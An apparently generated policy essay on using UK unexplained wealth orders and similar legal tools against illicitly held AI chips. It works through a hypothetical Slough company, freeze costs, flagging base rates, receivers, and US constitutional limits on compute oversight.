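Suppose a company in Slough with £20 million of known funds bought 2,000 AI chips last month for £60 million. Singaporean authorities are investigating one of its directors for fraud over earlier chip orders. If the company had no such director, the court could not make a wealth order, however odd the purchase looked, because the Act requires a link to serious crime or foreign public office.

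The company seems to be £40 million short, but the court has to allow for any secured loan it could plausibly have had:

unexplained sum = price − known funds − plausible borrowing

The financing that Apollo led for xAI's leased chips covered about 65% of their price. On those terms the company could have borrowed £39 million, leaving only £1 million unexplained. A judge might doubt that anyone would lend so much to a little-known company without a large customer. If lenders would advance only 30%, the unexplained amount would be £22 million. The income test is therefore fairly weak in an industry that buys so much of its equipment on credit. The authority could instead rely on reasonable suspicion that the company obtained the chips through unlawful conduct, which does not require an unexplained amount.

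Suppose the court makes the order, freezes the chips and allows 28 days for a reply.

The company might send complete invoices, which would show where the chips came from but not who supplied the other £40 million. It would also need bank records showing, for example, that two shareholders had invested the money, and evidence of where those shareholders got it. If the seller confirms the identifiers and the bank confirms the payments, the authority should drop the case. It must then tell the High Court, which has to lift the freeze. The company keeps its chips, although the authority can reopen the case if new evidence appears.

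Forged invoices that addressed every question would also prevent the presumption from arising. Anyone who knowingly signed the false statement would risk prison, but the authority would still have to prove its case against the chips. The authority should therefore check the papers with outsiders such as the seller and the landlord.

Alternatively, the company might produce a lease showing that a financing company in Jersey owns the chips and charges £18 million a year for them. The £40 million gap would disappear, because the Slough company never paid £60 million. It still "holds" the chips under the Act if it effectively controls them, so the authority was right to question it. Its known funds would cover about 13 months of rent.

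The authority would then need to find out, probably through a second order, how the financing company paid for the chips. If the director's brother owns the financing company and it has no other customers, the lease has only moved the question of where the money came from to another company. If a pension fund owns the financing company, the Slough company may have nothing worth recovering except the rest of the lease. When the authority starts a recovery claim, the Act generally requires it to serve the claim on anyone else it thinks holds an interest it wants to take, wherever they live, so the financing company would get a hearing.

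If the company instead did not answer and had no reasonable excuse, the law would presume that the state can take the chips. Under the *Criminal Finances Act 2017*, the authority has 48 hours after the deadline, not counting weekends and holidays, to apply for a longer freeze or a similar order. Otherwise the court has to lift the first freeze. If the company owns the chips outright and never proves a lawful origin, it will probably lose all £60 million.

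But if the silent company was leasing the chips, the presumption would cover only its lease. A careful smuggler could therefore hold title to the chips through one company and operate them through another. If the authority knows about both companies, it should name both from the start. This is a practical reason for registers to list title-holders and operators separately.

### What a freeze would cost

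A house usually keeps most of its value during an 18-month case. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, the calculation for the Slough company is:

£60 million × 0.7^1.5 ≈ £35 million

Even after nine months, the chips would be worth only about £46 million.

The 30% is an assumption, and good evidence on resale prices is scarce. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts. An even spread over six years would leave a book value of £45 million after 18 months. But the market price may differ, and it could fall quickly when Nvidia releases a better chip.

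The chips would lose this value even without a freeze. A freeze harms the owner by preventing them from selling the chips or earning money with them in the meantime. If customers paid £1.50 per chip-hour and used the chips 70% of the time, 2,000 chips would bring in about £28 million over the 18 months, before electricity and other costs. An owner who had to switch them off would lose that income as well as the chance to sell early.

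Courts can avoid much of this loss. A British interim freeze bars everyone with an interest in the property from dealing with it, but the court can make exceptions that let a business continue. The court could forbid the Slough company to sell, move or pledge the chips while letting it serve existing customers. This works well when the doubt is about who paid for the chips, but it would not help if the authority feared what the company was computing with them.

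The existing right to compensation for an interim freeze is narrow, and the owner has only three months after the freeze ends to apply. A compute version should require the authority to pay for proven losses when the owner answers fully and wins. That would be expensive for the authority, but it would give officials a good reason to let the chips keep running.

### Few wrongdoers among many holders

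Suppose that 1,000 companies have large compute holdings and 10 of them hold chips illicitly. A trigger, such as a mismatch between purchases and power use, flags 80% of the illicit holders and 5% of the rest:

10 × 0.80 = 8 illicit holders

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 lawful holders

The authority would flag about 58 companies, of which 8, or 14%, would be illicit. It would miss two other illicit companies. If each flagged company had £60 million of chips and the authority froze them all, it would freeze about £3 billion of lawful equipment and £480 million of illicit equipment.

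The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Illicit holders flagged | Lawful holders flagged | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| Trigger catches every illicit holder | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| Trigger flags only 0.5% of lawful holders | 8 | about 5 | 62% |
| 100 of the 1,000 holders are illicit | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Officials could trust a flag much more if better records cleared lawful holders. Catching the last two illicit holders would add little to that trust. If both parties had confirmed every transfer in a chip register, most lawful companies' holdings would match the register, and those companies would never come under suspicion. Location checks could clear others.

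Nobody knows the real share of illicit holders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how governments could prevent an AI catastrophe, includes a related open question about how many chips governments could not quickly locate and monitor. The share of illicit holders is probably higher among the smaller cloud companies that smuggled chips seem to pass through than among all large holders. Focusing on those companies could make a flag more reliable, but an honest small company would then face more questions than Google does.

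A simple letter asking for records should come before any court order. Suppose that 90% of the lawful companies can clear themselves by sending records that the seller confirms, and only one of the eight illicit holders can produce papers good enough to pass. About 12 companies would remain, 7 of them illicit. An application for a court order would then be much easier to justify.

A letter warns the holder, who could then move the chips. At eight chips to a server, 2,000 chips fill 250 servers, which a few lorries could remove over a weekend. If the risk of removal is serious, then on the day the letter arrives, a court could ban moving the servers but let them keep running. The ban would have very little effect on an honest company unless it was about to sell.

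### Lawful money and unlawful chips

A wealth order is mainly a way of finding dirty money, but smuggled chips are often bought with clean money. A large Chinese technology company could easily pass an income test by showing that it earned £60 million honestly, even if it spent the money on smuggled H100s. A duty to explain compute should therefore require the buyer to give the history of each chip, and to explain the source of the money only when the buyer seems unable to afford the purchase. British courts could probably demand both already, because a wealth order can require the respondent to explain how they obtained the property and to provide any other related information the court specifies.

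Taking the chips would be harder, because conduct abroad has to be a crime in both countries, as in the GKC case. A trader in Jakarta who resold H100s without an American licence might break American rules without committing a crime in Indonesia. Lying to a supplier about the buyer is a better basis for a case, because many countries treat it as fraud. Even then, under British law, a later buyer could keep the chips if he paid a fair price and had no reason to suspect anything.

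Renters fit the analogy even less well. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for six months has a contract but no chips for the state to take. Asking who the customer is and who pays its bills makes sense, but the useful penalty for refusing to answer is to end the service. A forfeiture case against the chips' owner would punish a company that may have done nothing wrong.

Freezing a data centre could also hurt innocent tenants. In the Chameleon Capital case, the court froze only bank accounts, so customers of Club 365, which Spotlight on Corruption describes as a luxury car leasing firm, could presumably keep using their cars. If the court had frozen a cloud company's servers, a hospital renting some of them could have lost a service overnight. Before ordering a shutdown, a court should at least require a list of tenants and give those tenants time to move their data.

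A duty to explain would work least well for model weights, because seizing one copy leaves any others in place. English courts have also traditionally been reluctant to treat confidential information as property, which could defeat an application before the holder had to explain anything. The duty could still produce evidence, such as a training log or a licence, that an investigator could compare with the results of a lineage test. The law would have to rely on penalties for false answers rather than seizure.

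### Alternatives to taking the chips

Cloud companies already commonly suspend customers' access, and Ansari rates suspension as deployable now. It would be a proportionate response to a customer that refuses to identify its owner, since the provider can restore service as soon as the customer answers. But, like customer checks, it doesn't reach companies that run their own chips or customers that move to a more lenient country. It also doesn't help establish how the provider obtained the hardware.

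Suppliers could refuse to repair or update chips whose owner won't explain them, but this would work slowly. At the CNAS proposal's estimated failure rate of 5% a year, an owner of 2,000 chips who could get no replacements would still have about 1,715 after three years. Withholding software updates might make the chips less useful sooner, but it could also leave security flaws in machines that innocent tenants use. Refusing licences for future purchases has a similar limit, because it stops a company from buying more chips but doesn't affect the ones it already has.

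Remote disabling would be much faster if it existed. Ansari describes designs in which a chip needs regular cryptographic permission to keep working, including one that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip controls could take 18 months to four years to develop, with several more years before enough chips had them.

Building such controls could also create serious security risks, which are hard to justify for enforcing a duty to keep receipts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that on-chip monitoring would be a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst a back door for watching all AI computing. A remote off-switch carries a similar danger, because anyone who stole the authority's keys might be able to shut down hospitals and banks as well as smugglers.

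A court-appointed receiver is more promising for a large holding. The receiver takes over managing frozen property, and under British law can have powers to keep a business running or sell assets before their value falls. The court can order the owner to hand over equipment and documents. It can also appoint a receiver at the later stage of a case, under the provision in Better Regulation's *Civil recovery management receivers*.

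A receiver for the Slough company could keep honest tenants, cut off any the authority had good reason to suspect, and hold the profits until the case ended. If the chips were losing value too quickly, the receiver could sell them and keep the money for whoever won. Finding someone competent to run 2,000 AI chips would be difficult. An accountant would have to hire a cloud company, which might compete with the owner and would learn a great deal about the owner's customers. The fees could also be too high for a small cluster.

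Some honest holders will never find their records, particularly for second-hand chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments buy chips outright or let owners keep control of them in monitored facilities. Governments could also pay a reduced price for broken chips and certify their destruction. A similar offer would suit owners with poor records and no sign of wrongdoing. It should exclude chips that officials already suspect were smuggled, since otherwise smugglers could sell them to the state.

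Governments could also reward good record-keeping. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* supports making federal permits easier to get for data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. Adding a chip inventory to those requirements would give new data centres a reason to document their hardware before anyone suspected them, but it would do little about existing clusters.

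### Legal limits in the United States

American officials could not simply copy the British order. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine the legal risks of licensing AI models and classifying AI research. They conclude that agencies would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. An order that could make a company lose its data centre would probably need new legislation too. BIS can ask for a chip's history when someone wants an export licence, but its legal authority to demand one from a domestic company that had never exported anything would be weak.

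Congress would also have to provide a fair procedure. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define a developer's entitlement to build a model, including when it begins, because the constitutional right to due process depends on having something to lose. Chips, by contrast, are plainly property, so their owner would be entitled to notice and a hearing before losing them for good. It is less certain that the hearing must come before a freeze, especially if the owner could move the chips in the meantime.

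### Searches of customers' data

A duty to report how many chips a customer rents carries much less constitutional risk than a duty to examine the customer's work. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that requiring reports of routine figures such as processing power and training time is likely lawful, because the third-party doctrine gives people less protection for information they have shared with a business. Encrypted training data is different because the customer has taken steps to keep even the provider from seeing it.

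The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, normally restricts the government, not private companies. But a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent. Lu compares cloud providers with internet companies that must report images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google had not become a government agent, partly because the law required it to report what it found but did not require it to search. A cloud company that noticed 2,000 unexplained chips in its own records could likewise report them. If a statute required the company to open customers' files to look for suspicious models, its claim that it was not a government agent would be much weaker.

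Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when a provider's software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. If courts applied the stricter view to compute, an official would need a warrant to inspect a customer's data even if a program had classified the work as suspicious. The simplest solution is for officials to use a flag only to ask for ownership and purchase records, and to get a warrant for anything more.

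### Compelled statements

The First Amendment protects against some compelled speech as well as censorship. Lu thinks the government could make a provider disclose routine facts about compute, but that demanding subjective judgements, such as whether a customer's model is dangerous, could be unconstitutional. She also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would compel speech, because courts have treated some computer code as expression. This argument is more contestable, since decryption code may be closer to a tool than to an opinion. Neither problem should affect a form that asks for serial numbers, dates and the seller's name.

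Weights raise less of a free-speech problem than their treatment as software might suggest. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case, and on a distinction between code that communicates ideas to people and code that only instructs a machine. They stress that *Bernstein* isn't binding and that the law is unsettled. Asking a company who gave it its weights also burdens it much less than forbidding it to publish them.

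Courts have left open how far the government can make a manufacturer help. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before a court could settle the question. Ordering Nvidia to send its existing sales records would be fairly ordinary, but ordering it to rewrite a chip's firmware so that the chip reports its location could raise that question again.

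American companies, unlike individuals, have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a company could not refuse to produce its invoices on that ground. A director could still refuse to testify about them. An American version of the British order would therefore work better if it relied more on company records and less on personal explanations.

### Trade secrets and compensation

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. Forfeiting smuggled chips shouldn't normally require payment, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over a forfeited car in *Bennis*. A less obvious risk is that disclosure could count as a taking, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and publishing a trade secret destroys it.

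AI companies have begun to use this argument. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the required disclosures threatened any actual trade secret. xAI has appealed. A list of every chip a developer bought, with prices, would be much more specific than the training-data disclosures, and competitors could learn a lot from it.

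If a rule leaves the property with some value, courts usually apply the *Penn Central* test, which weighs the rule's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The test's results are hard to predict. *TakeTok*, a legal comment on the 2024 law that threatened to ban TikTok, applies the test to bans on foreign web services and argues that the government doesn't owe compensation. A temporary suspension of cloud access should be easier to defend than a ban, although a small provider might lose its whole business while waiting for a decision.

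A confidential reply to the government would avoid most of the trade-secret problem. Musser recommends that laws be clear about whether officials may later publish what companies submit, because a company can have a claim if the government breaks a promise of secrecy. He also recommends giving companies a way to seek compensation without suing in federal court. The Supreme Court accepted arbitration for the pesticide companies in *Monsanto*, but an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that had no compensation procedure. For chips, the statute could keep serial numbers and prices confidential, let the holder dispute any disclosure before an arbitrator, and publish only the number of orders and their results.
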